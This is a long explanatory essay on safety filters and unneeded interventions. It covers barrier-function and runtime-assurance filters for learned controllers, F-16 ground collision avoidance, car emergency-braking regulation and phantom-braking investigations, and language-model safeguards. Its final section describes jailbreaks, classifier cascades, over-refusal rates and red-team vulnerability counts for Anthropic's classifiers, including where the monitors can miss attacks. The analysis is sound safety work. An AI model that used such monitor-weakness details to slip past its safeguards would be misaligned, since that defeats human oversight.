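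The barrier filter makes the smallest correction at each instant, which may not minimize the total correction. Braking slightly now may avoid a large correction later, or it may turn out to be unnecessary. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) adds a learned estimate of future corrections and keeps the original barrier condition. In 100 simulated collision-avoidance cases, the average intervention effort was about 50% lower than with a conventional barrier filter, although the theory does not guarantee an improvement. Because effort measures the size of the corrections, the reduction could come from gentler interventions, fewer unnecessary ones, or both.

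### Handing control back

After the filter takes over, the system needs a rule for when to return control to the learned controller. Returning it as soon as the check succeeds can make control switch rapidly between the two, which engineers call chattering.

In the braking example, the filter assumes the car brakes at 4 m/s², but it actually brakes at 6 m/s², so at 20 m/s each second of full braking adds about 10 m to h. Suppose the learned controller coasts whenever it has control, which reduces h by 20 m each second. If the filter brakes for a tenth of a second, h rises by about 1 m and the learned controller takes over. Within a twentieth of a second, h is back at zero and the filter brakes again. The passengers feel several jolts a second, and the intervention log fills with entries for one obstacle.

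Hysteresis, which prevents the same problem in plant permissives, also helps here. The filter could take over below h = 0 and return control only above h = 5 m. Each period of braking would then last about half a second. A wider gap between the thresholds reduces the number of changes of control but lengthens each interruption, including unnecessary ones.

Dunlap and colleagues arrange the choices in four levels. Plan A is the main controller. Plan B is an unlatched filter, which may give control back at the next time step. Plan C is a backup that stays latched until a specified condition holds. It is used when Plan B is not enough, when a fault has undermined Plan B, or when an operator wants to pause and investigate. Plan D acts immediately to prevent the loss of the vehicle. In a spacecraft, it might point the solar panels at the sun and the antenna at the earth and then wait.

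Latching the override is useful when a fault persists, because the learned controller would probably repeat its mistake. But latching also prolongs the effect of a single false reading, as the memory circuit for a reactor's emergency injection does.

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, replace most of the switching with a mixture. Their system, AutoSafe, sends the vehicle (1 − λ) times the learned command plus λ times the safe command. The weight is

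λ = (exp(p(1 − m)) − 1)/(exp(p) − 1),

where m is the remaining safety margin, from 1 deep inside the safe set to 0 at its edge, and p determines how late the safe command begins to dominate. With half the margin left, λ is 0.38 if p is 1 and 0.08 if p is 5. At the edge λ is 1, and the safe command takes over completely.

Mixing the filter's commands with the learned controller's avoids abrupt changes, but the learned controller almost never has full control of the vehicle. The filter makes small, nearly continuous interventions instead of occasional large ones, so counting them no longer makes much sense.

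Cao and colleagues were mainly interested in networks that keep learning while a filter protects them. They tested AutoSafe against a hard switch on four simulated tasks, with five random seeds each. Neither system broke a safety limit when balancing a pole on a cart, but AutoSafe averaged a score of 478 and the hard switch 385. AutoSafe also had no violations when flying a quadrotor to a target and scored 741, while the hard switch averaged 50 violations and scored 17.5. They did not report how many interventions were unneeded in these comparisons.

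A further test on the cart tracked how often the backup intervened. The backup always steered the cart towards the centre of the track, while the network had to hold it at the centre, 10 cm away or 20 cm away. With the hard switch, interventions became less frequent at first, but for the two off-centre targets the decline stopped after about 20,000 steps. Cao and colleagues explain that when the backup's command replaces the network's, the network learns little about which of its own commands would have avoided the intervention. A filter can therefore keep intervening despite further training because its backup and the task have different aims.

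### How often filters intervene in experiments

The 2021 docking comparison focused on whether filters work and how much computation they need. In a simulation, a 12 kg spacecraft started 9.85 km from another and approached it with thrusters limited to 1 N on each axis. The speed limit was 0.2 m/s at contact and rose by about 4 m/s per kilometre of distance, with a separate limit of 10 m/s on each axis. Without a filter, an aggressive controller that did not account for these limits exceeded them.

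Dunlap and colleagues then added four filters in turn. Two used a formula for h and two simulated a backup manoeuvre towards an orbit where the spacecraft could wait without using fuel. In each pair, one filter switched controllers and the other corrected the command. All four kept the spacecraft within its limits. The simulation-based switch chattered, while the correcting filters acted earlier and more smoothly. Average computing time, relative to the formula-based switch, was 3.25 times as long for formula-based correction, 11.31 times for the simulation-based switch and 13.33 times for simulation-based correction.

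The study did not measure unneeded interventions. The thrusters were strong enough that every state within the speed limits was also safe, so the designers avoided the hardest part of the problem, which is guessing where recovery becomes impossible. Much of a filter's caution comes from that guess.

*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) directly addresses how often a filter intervenes. It begins with two small artificial systems. In one, the untrusted controller moves from the starting state to a second state that is still within limits, but from which every command leads to failure. A filter that only checks whether the next state is within limits allows the move. Looking further ahead does not solve the problem, because the path to failure can always be longer than the prediction.

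In the other system, the untrusted controller moves to the second state and back indefinitely without causing harm. The backup would fail if it took over in the second state, so a filter that requires a working backup at every step never lets the untrusted controller act. All of the filter's interventions are therefore unnecessary.

Miller and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to choose between the two controllers. The network received a reward for each step it left the untrusted controller in charge and a penalty for reaching an unsafe state. They set the penalty at r/(γⁿ(1 − γ)), where r is the largest reward for one step, γ is the discount factor (below 1) applied to rewards for each step of delay, and n is the number of states. Even when discounted for the latest possible failure, this penalty outweighs all the reward the network could collect, so the best possible policy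 avoids failure whenever it can. Training only approximates that policy, so in practice the evidence of safety came from testing the trained networks and keeping those that had not failed.

The comparison method used reachability analysis to calculate all the states the vehicle might reach, and switched to the backup if any lay outside the permitted set. The table gives the average share of time each method left the untrusted controller in charge, across 100 randomised runs of each scenario. Neither method had a safety failure in these runs.

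| Scenario | Learned switching | Reachability |
|---|---|---|
| Car following another at a safe distance | 65.3% | 19.5% |
| Vehicle following a leader on a curved path | 56.6% | 7.4% |
| The same with an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% |
| Aircraft following a leader among obstacles | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| Four aircraft following a leader | 46.8% | 53.8% |

Many of the reachability method's interventions in the first, second and fourth scenarios were probably avoidable, since the learned switch intervened less and nothing went wrong. In the other two scenarios, the learned switch was more cautious. Miller and colleagues conclude that training found a safe policy there but not the best one. The figures measure unneeded interventions only indirectly, because the two methods steer the vehicle into different situations, some of which need more interventions than others.

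Some of the separate runs with altered starting conditions failed. In the car-following scenario, the reachability method broke the safety limit in one of three variations, and a simulation-based method that needs less computation did so in two. The reachability failure is surprising because Miller and colleagues had calculated the set of states from which the backup could recover in this scenario. Perhaps the altered starting state lay outside that set. The learned switch did not fail in any variation.

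Kim and colleagues found that filters for more realistic vehicles have the same weakness as the second tiny system. They compared model predictive shielding with the backup control barrier function, which simulates the backup manoeuvre and corrects the command using barrier conditions along the simulated path. Both filters evaluate a command by whether the backup would work now or very soon, even if the main controller could safely continue without it.

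The third filter, gatekeeper, calculates T*, the longest time, up to a horizon T_H, that the main controller could stay in control before a safe switch to the backup. If T* is above zero, the main controller keeps control. Model predictive shielding checks only one switching time, the next update, which gatekeeper also checks. Gatekeeper therefore accepts every state that model predictive shielding accepts, and sometimes more. Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for the backup barrier filter, except for states at the edge of the region where it leaves the command unchanged.

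They then simulated two tasks, running each five times from random starting conditions. In the first, a small robot had to travel along a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The only shelter was a pocket in the side wall. In the second, a car drove at 10 m/s in a clear motorway lane. Its backup manoeuvre was to change to an empty lane further across, but another vehicle was moving in the lane between them.

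| Steps left to the main controller | Backup barrier function | Model predictive shielding | gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 28.8% | 55.3% | 87.5% |
| Motorway | 60.8% | 67.5% | 100% |

The motorway result is the clearest measurement of unneeded interventions in these studies. With gatekeeper, the main controller drove every step and the car finished safely, so the first intervention by each of the other filters was unneeded. Any later interventions resulted from the first. Model predictive shielding moves the car out of a clear lane when waiting one more interval would make the lane change unsafe, because the car would then lose its escape route.

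In the hallway, some interventions were necessary because the robot had to take shelter, and the percentages do not separate these from unneeded ones. With the first two filters, the robot retreated to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached and never reached its goal. With gatekeeper, it sheltered once, left the pocket when a later retreat was still possible, and reached its goal.

The study ran only five trials per task, and one of the researchers, Panagou, had also helped to develop gatekeeper. The main controllers were conventional, as in the docking and switching studies, so the percentages do not measure how often a filter would interrupt a neural network. Gatekeeper's advantage also depends on predicting what the main controller and everything around it will do. The search horizon in the hallway was 10 s, long enough for a real pedestrian or driver to do something unexpected. Kim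 and colleagues note that gatekeeper behaves almost like model predictive shielding when the horizon is too short.

*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) replaces the single backup manoeuvre with many control sequences, sampled at each step. The filter overrides the main controller only if the chance of drawing a safe sequence after the proposed command is at most ε, which the designer sets. If ε is zero and the model is correct, the filter intervenes only when accepting the command would make failure certain, so every intervention is necessary. In the braking example, the filter would then leave the main controller in charge until the car was 37 m from the obstacle on a dry road, with no allowance for error.

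Other recent filters use a neural network to estimate how close the vehicle will come to danger if it takes the best evasive action. *ConDR* (2026) reports both collisions and interventions for several such filters, with 400 simulated starts per random seed. In two of its tasks, a vehicle that flew straight ahead had to escape a pursuer. Without a filter, it collided in 14% to 22% of runs from starting points known to be safe. By the counterfactual test, any intervention in the other runs, at least 78%, would have been unneeded. The ConDR filter had the lowest collision rate without intervening more often. This is good evidence that a better estimate of danger can improve safety without extra caution, but an overall intervention rate does not show how many interventions occurred in runs that would have ended safely anyway.

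### What the guarantees assume

A proof that a filter keeps a vehicle safe applies to a mathematical model of the vehicle. Hobbs and colleagues point out that real systems generally differ from their models, and that a significant difference invalidates the guarantee. The guarantee also covers only vehicles that are inside the safe set when the filter starts.

Designers can include some of the uncertainty in the model. In *Enforcing Safety at Runtime for Systems with Disturbances* (Abate and Coogan, 2020), the barrier condition contains a disturbance w, such as a gust of wind, and the chosen command must satisfy the condition for every w in a stated range. If the range has flat sides and corners, the filter needs to check only the corners. The drawback is that the filter always assumes the worst gust, which usually does not come. The car filter that assumes 4 m/s² on a dry road has the same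 drawback.

The guarantee does not hold outside the stated range, although the filter may still help. On an icy road where the car can brake at only 1.5 m/s², stopping from 20 m/s takes 133 m. The filter still takes over 54 m from the obstacle, the car travels 4 m during the delay, and it hits the obstacle at about 16 m/s instead of 20 m/s.

Sensor errors have similar effects. If the sensor overstates the distance by 10 m, the filter takes over at a true distance of 44 m. On a dry road, the car still stops in time because the filter assumes cautious braking. On a wet road, it hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. If the sensor understates the distance by 10 m, the filter takes over 10 m earlier, which adds unneeded interventions. Delays also matter. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that the surroundings keep changing while a robot senses and computes, and an action that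 suited the old position may not suit the new one.

A safety filter cannot react to an obstacle that goes completely undetected. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose internal model loses track of a hidden obstacle and predicts a clear path. A safety filter that reads the same model will approve that path. The filter in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) is deliberately kept outside the learned parts of the system, which protects it from their mistakes but not from a blocked camera that supplies both. A reactor's injection function and its permissive depend on shared pressure transmitters in the same way.

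For the guarantee to hold, Abate and Coogan also require a region that contains no unsafe state and a backup controller that keeps the system inside it under any disturbance. A stationary car meets this requirement in an empty car park, but perhaps not in a motorway lane, where another vehicle can hit it.

Even with a good backup, the system may reach a state where no available command satisfies the filter's condition. An optimising filter then has no solution to send. Model predictive shielding runs the backup anyway, without assurance that it will succeed. Designers have to decide in advance what the filter should do in this case.

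A safety filter that does not suit the robot can be worse than none. In tests by Cao and colleagues, a four-legged robot learning to walk over uneven ground averaged 1,896 safety violations without a filter and 17,502 with a barrier-function filter. The developers of a competing method set up that filter, so the figures may not show how well it would work if someone else set it up. But a barrier condition derived for the wrong dynamics can push a robot into states it would otherwise have avoided.

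*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses a neural network as the safety check. It compares the network's safety estimate at each step with its estimate at the next, and adjusts the switching threshold according to the error. In tests, this led to fewer unsafe actions than fixed thresholds, without excessive switching. The guarantee limits only the average rate of actions that the network rates as unsafe, so if the network consistently rates a dangerous state as safe, the vehicle can stay within that limit and still crash.

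## When aircraft and cars allow automatic collision avoidance to act

Like a safety filter, two systems already in service decide when to take control from whoever is flying or driving. The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls the aircraft up when the pilot is about to fly into the ground. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) stops a car when neither the driver nor the cruise control has braked for an obstacle. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked avoiding needless interventions above preventing crashes. Car regulators have mostly specified which collisions AEB must prevent and left manufacturers to decide how much needless braking is acceptable.

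### The last moment to pull up

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, busy with another task or unconscious after a hard turn. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) called this the leading cause of aircraft losses in the US Air Force, despite a decade of work on warning systems. The warnings often sounded when there was no danger, so pilots learned to ignore them or turned the systems off.

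Auto GCAS automatically rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up if a crash is imminent. According to *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014), the Air Force planned to begin fielding it in autumn 2014. The system combines a digital terrain map with the aircraft's position and velocity. Its computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now, and compares that path with the highest terrain nearby plus a margin for map and navigation errors. The recovery starts when the predicted path would no longer clear the terrain by that margin.

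Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 250 m/s, banked so steeply that it needs a second to roll upright. It loses 125 m during the roll. A 5 g pull then bends its path upward with a net acceleration of about 40 m/s², along an arc of radius v²/a, or about 1,560 m. The aircraft loses another 210 m before it levels out, so the recovery has to begin at least 335 m above the ground, plus the margin.

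A pilot attacking a ground target might plan to begin pulling out at 400 m. If the designers added a one-second safety margin, the system would take over at 460 m and interrupt a pilot who was in full control. Auto GCAS can act late because mountains do not move and the air above them is usually empty. It does not detect other aircraft, so Lockheed Martin and the US government developed a separate system for avoiding them.

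### Why needless pull-ups rank above missed ones

The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* ranks the requirements for automatic ground collision avoidance. First, the system must do no harm. The recovery must not injure the pilot, overstress the aircraft or send it out of control, and the pilot must be able to intervene. Second, under "Do Not Interfere", the system may act only when a collision is imminent. Avoiding the ground comes last, so if the system cannot confirm that a collision is imminent, it should leave the pilot in control.

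Reactor designers tend to have the opposite priority, but a pilot whom the system fails to save is no worse off than in an F-16 without it. A needless pull-up can distract or disorient a pilot, and if this happens often, pilots will turn the system off. A system that could prevent 95% of these crashes but was switched off half the time would prevent fewer than half of them, so a system that could prevent only 80% would do better if it always stayed on. The evidence that pilots react this way comes largely from warning systems, but it is stronger than the evidence about reactor operators overriding injection, because pilots had actually switched the older systems off.

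Lowering the landing gear inhibits Auto GCAS, because every landing brings the aircraft down to the terrain on purpose. The gear position works as a permissive that reflects the pilot's intention, like the mode switch in a boiling water reactor. If the pilot forgets to lower the gear, the system stays active and should treat the approach as a collision. Preventing gear-up landings was one aim of the early flight tests. But with the gear down, Auto GCAS cannot protect an aircraft that approaches a hillside instead of a runway. Losing a reliable position or usable terrain data also has to inhibit the system, because its prediction would be meaningless. The pilot can also override a recovery, according to Defence Blog.

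An American and Swedish team tested an early version in late 1998. In 29 flights they made more than 350 test manoeuvres, including dives at the ground and at mountainsides, and looked for ordinary combat tasks that the system might disrupt. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* describes how engineers developed nuisance criteria using a Pilot Activated Recovery System, which recovers the aircraft when the pilot triggers it. Pilots presumably trigger it at the latest moment they would start a recovery themselves, so an automatic pull-up that starts later than that should rarely feel needless. According to the paper, designers can "basically eliminate nuisances". This is the judgement of people who worked on the system, and a nuisance rate per flight hour would be easier to check.

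The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credits Auto GCAS with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots since 2014. AFRL gave this figure in connection with a national commission's December 2020 report on military aviation safety, so the total is probably higher now. The evidence for some saves is direct. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes the fourth confirmed save, in which video from the head-up display shows the aircraft recovering while its pilot was unconscious. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* also cites a forecast that the system will prevent more than 26 collisions over the life of the newer F-35 fleet.

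### Time to collision on the road

A car has no map of its obstacles, so AEB uses radar, cameras or both to find vehicles and people in or near its path and estimate their distance and closing speed. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time to collision. A car moving at 20 m/s has a time to collision of two seconds with a stationary lorry 40 m ahead. If the lorry is moving at 10 m/s in the same direction, the time is four seconds.

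A car braking at a constant rate a from speed v must start, at the latest, when the time to collision is v/(2a), so a faster car must brake earlier. Swerving takes about the same time at any speed. Moving 2 m sideways with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds.

| Speed | Latest braking at 9 m/s², before collision | Latest swerve, before collision |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 0.6 s | 0.9 s |
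| 80 km/h | 1.2 s | 0.9 s |
| 100 km/h | 1.5 s | 0.9 s |

At 40 km/h, automatic emergency braking (AEB) can wait to brake until the driver can no longer steer around the obstacle. Above roughly 58 km/h, it must brake while the driver could still steer around it, so it will sometimes interrupt drivers who were about to change lanes. It must also identify the obstacle from further away, with less certainty. Wet roads and slow brakes make both problems worse. Raising the speed at which AEB must prevent a collision therefore tends to increase needless braking, unless sensors or predictions improve.

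### What the American and UN rules require

In May 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a standard for automatic emergency braking (AEB) on cars and light trucks. The standard, usually called FMVSS 127, is published in the eCFR as *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*. UN Regulation 152 covers AEB on cars and light vans in the European Union and many other countries.

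| | FMVSS 127 | UN Regulation 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds at which AEB must work for a vehicle ahead | Above 10 and below 145 km/h | At least 10 to 60 km/h |
| Speeds at which it must work for a pedestrian | Above 10 and below 73 km/h | At least 20 to 60 km/h |
| Check on needless braking | Two track tests | A general duty to avoid it, which the manufacturer demonstrates to the approval authority |
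| Off switch for the driver | Forbidden, with narrow exceptions | Allowed, if it takes at least two deliberate actions |

The American speed ranges are wider than the range of speeds tested. In some tests, the car must avoid a stationary vehicle without help from the driver at speeds from 10 to 80 km/h. In other tests, between 70 and 100 km/h, the tester presses the brake about a second after the warning, and the automatic system must add the rest of the braking needed. Each approach starts at a steady speed, five seconds from collision, which at 80 km/h is 111 m from a stationary vehicle.

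One false-activation test uses a steel plate like those road crews lay over trenches, 2.4 m by 3.7 m and 25 mm thick, which can reflect radar as strongly as a car. In the other, according to 4activeSystems' *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, the car passes between two stationary vehicles outside its path. The car fails if automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more to the deceleration from the driver's own braking. It would still pass if automatic braking added 0.2 g for a second, which would slow it by 7 km/h.

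The test conditions exclude much of what causes AEB errors on real roads. Testers may not drive under bridges or signs, towards a low sun, or in rain or fog, and they keep the area beside the car clear apart from the test objects. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* reports that truck drivers commenting on a separate proposal for heavy vehicles described false braking for the shadow of an overpass and for guardrails on a curve. UN Regulation 152 instead gives example scenarios for the manufacturer's assessment, including turns at junctions and a curve lined with guardrails. These scenarios cover more ordinary traffic than the two American tests, but the outcome depends more on the manufacturer's evidence and the authority's judgement.

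The UN rule lets the driver interrupt the braking with an action that shows awareness, such as pressing the accelerator hard or using the indicator. In the United States, manufacturers commonly let drivers override the braking by accelerating or steering firmly, but FMVSS 127 prohibits a general off switch. It permits deactivation in police vehicles, in low-range four-wheel drive, in tow mode, and when another active system would interfere with AEB.

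These exceptions resemble operating bypasses in a plant. AEB must return to its default mode each time the driver starts the car, unless the driver left the car in low-range drive. A driver who unhitches a trailer and forgets to turn off tow mode may therefore have no AEB until the next start. IEEE 603 would not allow such a gap in a reactor.

### The dispute over the American rule

Soon after the standard was published, carmakers objected that it would cause more braking for obstacles that are not there (Boigon, 2024, *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking, automakers say*). The relation between speed and warning time supports the objection somewhat, although the carmakers also had an interest in a cheaper rule. In November 2024, NHTSA granted parts of their petitions but left the standard largely unchanged (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems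 for Light Vehicles*, 2024). Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, challenged the standard in court on 17 January 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the court suspended the case at the end of February so that the new administration could review the rule, and the case remained suspended in April 2026.

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the automatic emergency braking deadline for major manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032. NHTSA's press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, calls this an extension, but the 2029 date remains law until the agency issues a final rule. The agency's main reason was missed demands rather than false ones. In preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had trouble avoiding contact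 at high speed and in low light. NHTSA also asked for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected braking, with 60 days for comments.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary, pointing out that the same department is hurrying driverless cars onto the road even though they also use automatic braking (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

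### Investigations of braking without an obstacle

NHTSA can investigate needless braking as a safety defect whether or not a car meets the standard. Its largest case, opened in February 2022, concerns Honda. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022) lists 278 complaints about an estimated 1,732,000 Accords and CR-Vs. In April 2024 the agency moved to an engineering analysis, the stage before a possible recall, and added newer models, bringing the total to nearly three million vehicles. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) lists 1,294 complaints. It also lists 47 alleged crashes and 93 alleged incidents with injuries, based on reports from all sources, including Honda.

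Honda suggested that some customers might not have understood the system and its limitations. Many owners wrote that dealers could not reproduce the braking or had told them it was normal. Honda and the owners could both be right, since a system may brake as designed when the driver sees no reason for it.

A second Honda case covers the Insight and the Passport. NHTSA opened it with 46 complaints, three of them alleging crashes, and an estimated 250,712 vehicles under investigation. The agency later upgraded it to an engineering analysis covering about 295,125 vehicles, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA expands investigation into Honda vehicles over inadvertent automatic emergency braking systems*. By then Honda had acknowledged 412 reports, according to Accardi's *Key Honda Safety System Under Investigation For Causing Crashes*. That is one report for every 716 vehicles, compared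 with one complaint for every 5,450 when the case opened, so the complaints that first reach the regulator can be a small fraction of the reports the manufacturer receives.

In February 2022 NHTSA also began investigating 416,000 Teslas. Automotive Fleet connects this case with the Autopilot driver-assistance system, and the braking interrupted automated driving as well as human driving. A smaller investigation of Freightliner trucks opened in May 2023 after 18 complaints of false braking, some of which described a truck stopping completely in its lane. That investigation was still active in late November 2026, according to Land Line.

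### Who decides how many unneeded interventions are too many

The Air Force buys Auto GCAS, flies with it and investigates its crashes, so the same organisation deals with the consequences of both missed and spurious activations. Its pilots helped define what counts as a nuisance activation before the system entered service. With AEB, the manufacturer chooses the thresholds, the driver experiences the results, and the regulator intervenes when complaints accumulate. FMVSS 127 limits braking in two staged situations but, unlike IEC 61511 in the process industry, does not call for a maximum rate of spurious activations.

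A few runs on a test track cannot establish such a rate. To show with 95% confidence that a car brakes needlessly no more than once in 100,000 miles, a manufacturer would need about 300,000 miles of representative driving without a single case. At that rate, an owner who drives 12,000 miles a year would experience needless braking about once in eight years and might not report it. Across a fleet of three million cars driven that much, it would happen 360,000 times a year. The 1,294 complaints about Honda are therefore a poor measure of how often its cars brake without cause.

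The public records for aircraft and cars are nearly opposite. For Auto GCAS, the Air Force and Lockheed Martin publicise how many aircraft and pilots it has saved, but an observer cannot weigh those saves against needless pull-ups. The saves are fairly convincing, because the system acts so late that few pilots who had not yet reacted would have recovered without it.

Complaints about AEB describe what went wrong, but a prevented crash usually leaves nothing for the police or an insurer to record, so researchers have to estimate the benefit by comparing the crash rates of cars with and without the system. NHTSA forecast that its standard would save at least 360 lives a year. Logs from the cars could show both the failures and the prevented crashes. In the larger Honda case, NHTSA requested stored data on braking events, but American Honda's reply shows that the request covered events connected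 with complaints, field reports and similar records, which would leave out most of the times the brakes worked as they should.

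## Safeguards on language models and the agents built on them

A language model such as Claude or ChatGPT writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train these models to decline harmful requests, but some users get answers anyway through methods called jailbreaks. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, therefore add a safety layer of classifiers, which are separately trained models that read the conversation and can stop it. A language model that can also run programs or use websites is called an agent, and the classifiers must check its actions as well as its words.

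For these safeguards, a demand is a request or action that would actually contribute to serious harm. Stopping anything else is an unneeded intervention, which developers call a false refusal or over-refusal.

### What the classifiers read and when they stop a reply

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's first published system, which had two classifiers. The input classifier read the user's request. The output classifier read the reply as the model wrote it and, after each token, estimated the probability that the complete reply would be harmful. The system stopped the reply if this estimate passed a threshold. Both classifiers were trained on artificial examples based on a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, the list permitted explanations of high-school chemistry and restricted content on purifying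 controlled chemicals.

Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds by first capping false refusals. On one public collection of conversations, for example, the classifiers could raise the false refusal rate by no more than half a percentage point. The researchers then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreak attempts within those caps. A plant designer who has to meet a maximum spurious trip rate works in much the same way.

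The output classifier can mistakenly stop a long, harmless reply at any of hundreds of points, because a single high score is enough to end it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Anthropic system that averages scores over neighbouring tokens, so an isolated spike does not end the reply. Like a time delay in plant logic, the averaging probably lets a harmful reply run slightly longer before the system stops it. The later system also evaluates the reply together with the request, because an answer can look harmless without the question.

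Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, describes two responses to a stop, depending on the product. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the app tells the user. Companies that connect their software directly to Fable 5 receive a refusal with a reason, unless they have arranged for another model to take over. The older model acts as a backup controller. Nobody has proved it safe, but it reduces the risk because it is less capable.

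A developer can also let the conversation continue and have people review the flag later. This avoids interrupting innocent users, but the review comes too late to stop a dangerous answer.

### Why most stops are mistaken when harm is rare

Suppose that one request in 100,000 is harmful, and that a classifier flags 95% of harmful requests and 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of ten million requests, 100 are harmful, and the classifier flags 95 of them. It also flags about 10,000 harmless requests, so only about 1% of the requests it flags are harmful.

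Catching every harmful request would barely change that share, which would still be 1%. Reducing the false flags has far more effect.

| Harmless requests flagged | Correct stops | Mistaken stops | Share of stops that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

The classifier in the first row may still be worth having. It cuts the number of harmful requests that get through from 100 to 5 and interrupts one harmless request in a thousand. Reactor designers accept similar odds for emergency injection. But a reactor's protection seldom acts, while a popular language model receives so many requests that even a tiny rate of false alarms affects thousands of people. Human review doesn't solve this either, because at two minutes per flag, reviewers would spend about 340 hours finding the 95 harmful requests.

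The share of stops that are correct also depends on who is sending the requests. If one request in a thousand were harmful, about half of the stops made by the same classifier at the same threshold would be correct.

### How a second check reduces false stops

Developers can send flagged requests to a second, more expensive classifier instead of stopping them at once. If the second classifier in the example had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm 90 of the 95 harmful requests and only 10 of the 10,000 harmless ones, so 90% of the stops would be correct. But both classifiers are likely to flag the same harmless questions if those questions look dangerous. If the second classifier repeated a fifth of the first one's mistakes, 2,000 harmless requests would still be stopped and only 4% of the stops would be correct. In both cases, the number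 of missed harmful requests would double from 5 to 10.

This is 2oo2 voting, and mistakes the two classifiers share limit it just as common-cause failures limit a vote between pressure transmitters. The classifiers have unequal roles, however. The first only decides which requests need a closer look, so designers can set its threshold low enough to miss very little. The second runs on a small part of the traffic, which reduces the compute needed.

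In Anthropic's later system, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the guarded model computes anyway as it writes. Above a threshold, the probe passes the exchange to a classifier, and the system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Because the scores are added, a high-confidence classifier score can outweigh a low-confidence probe score, which a yes-or-no vote would not allow. But the classifier does not run on exchanges that the probe passes as harmless, so it cannot correct the probe's misses.

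The probe and the classifier disagreed more often than two classifiers did, and combining them stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, with less compute. Plant engineers likewise use transmitters of different makes so that they are less likely to fail together. The comparison used jailbreak attempts, so it is better evidence about missed harm than about false refusals. The probe and the classifier learned from largely the same examples, so they may miss some of the same attacks.

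Cunningham and colleagues tested the whole system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, scoring conversations without acting on them (a shadow deployment). The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the second check, which cleared about 99% of those exchanges, so the complete system flagged 0.05% of the traffic. If one request in 100,000 was harmful, as in the example, at most 2% of those flags were correct.

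### Published rates of false refusal and missed harm

Anthropic built its first prototype safeguard to withstand attack. Outsiders spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and none found a jailbreak that worked on all ten. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, so it would have been unusable as a product.

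An improved version, limited to chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 from Claude.ai. It blocked 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider list of weapons, it refused about 1.74% of traffic. Refusals rose more noticeably for harmless chemistry questions than for traffic as a whole, so an average understates the effect on chemists.

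The later study's refusal rate of 0.05% is almost eight times lower than the 0.38% it cites for the earlier design, but the study also rebuilt that design, and the rebuilt version refused only 0.073% of traffic, probably because it had stricter caps on false refusals. In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

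| Anthropic system | Computing cost, relative to the earlier design | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier reading request and reply together | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

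The final system clearly costs less, but it refused slightly more often than the two before it, and the evidence that it misses less harm is weak. The 198,000 attempts found one serious vulnerability. They would have found about four at the earlier design's rate, and a difference that small could be due to chance.

These discovery rates are also not probabilities of failure on demand, because a valve fails more or less at random, whereas an attacker who finds a jailbreak can use it repeatedly and pass it on. The number of vulnerabilities found depends on how hard people looked and what Anthropic paid them to find.

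In tests described in the June 2026 system card, Anthropic gave Fable 5 harmless prompts on sensitive subjects in seven languages, and harmful prompts on the same subjects.

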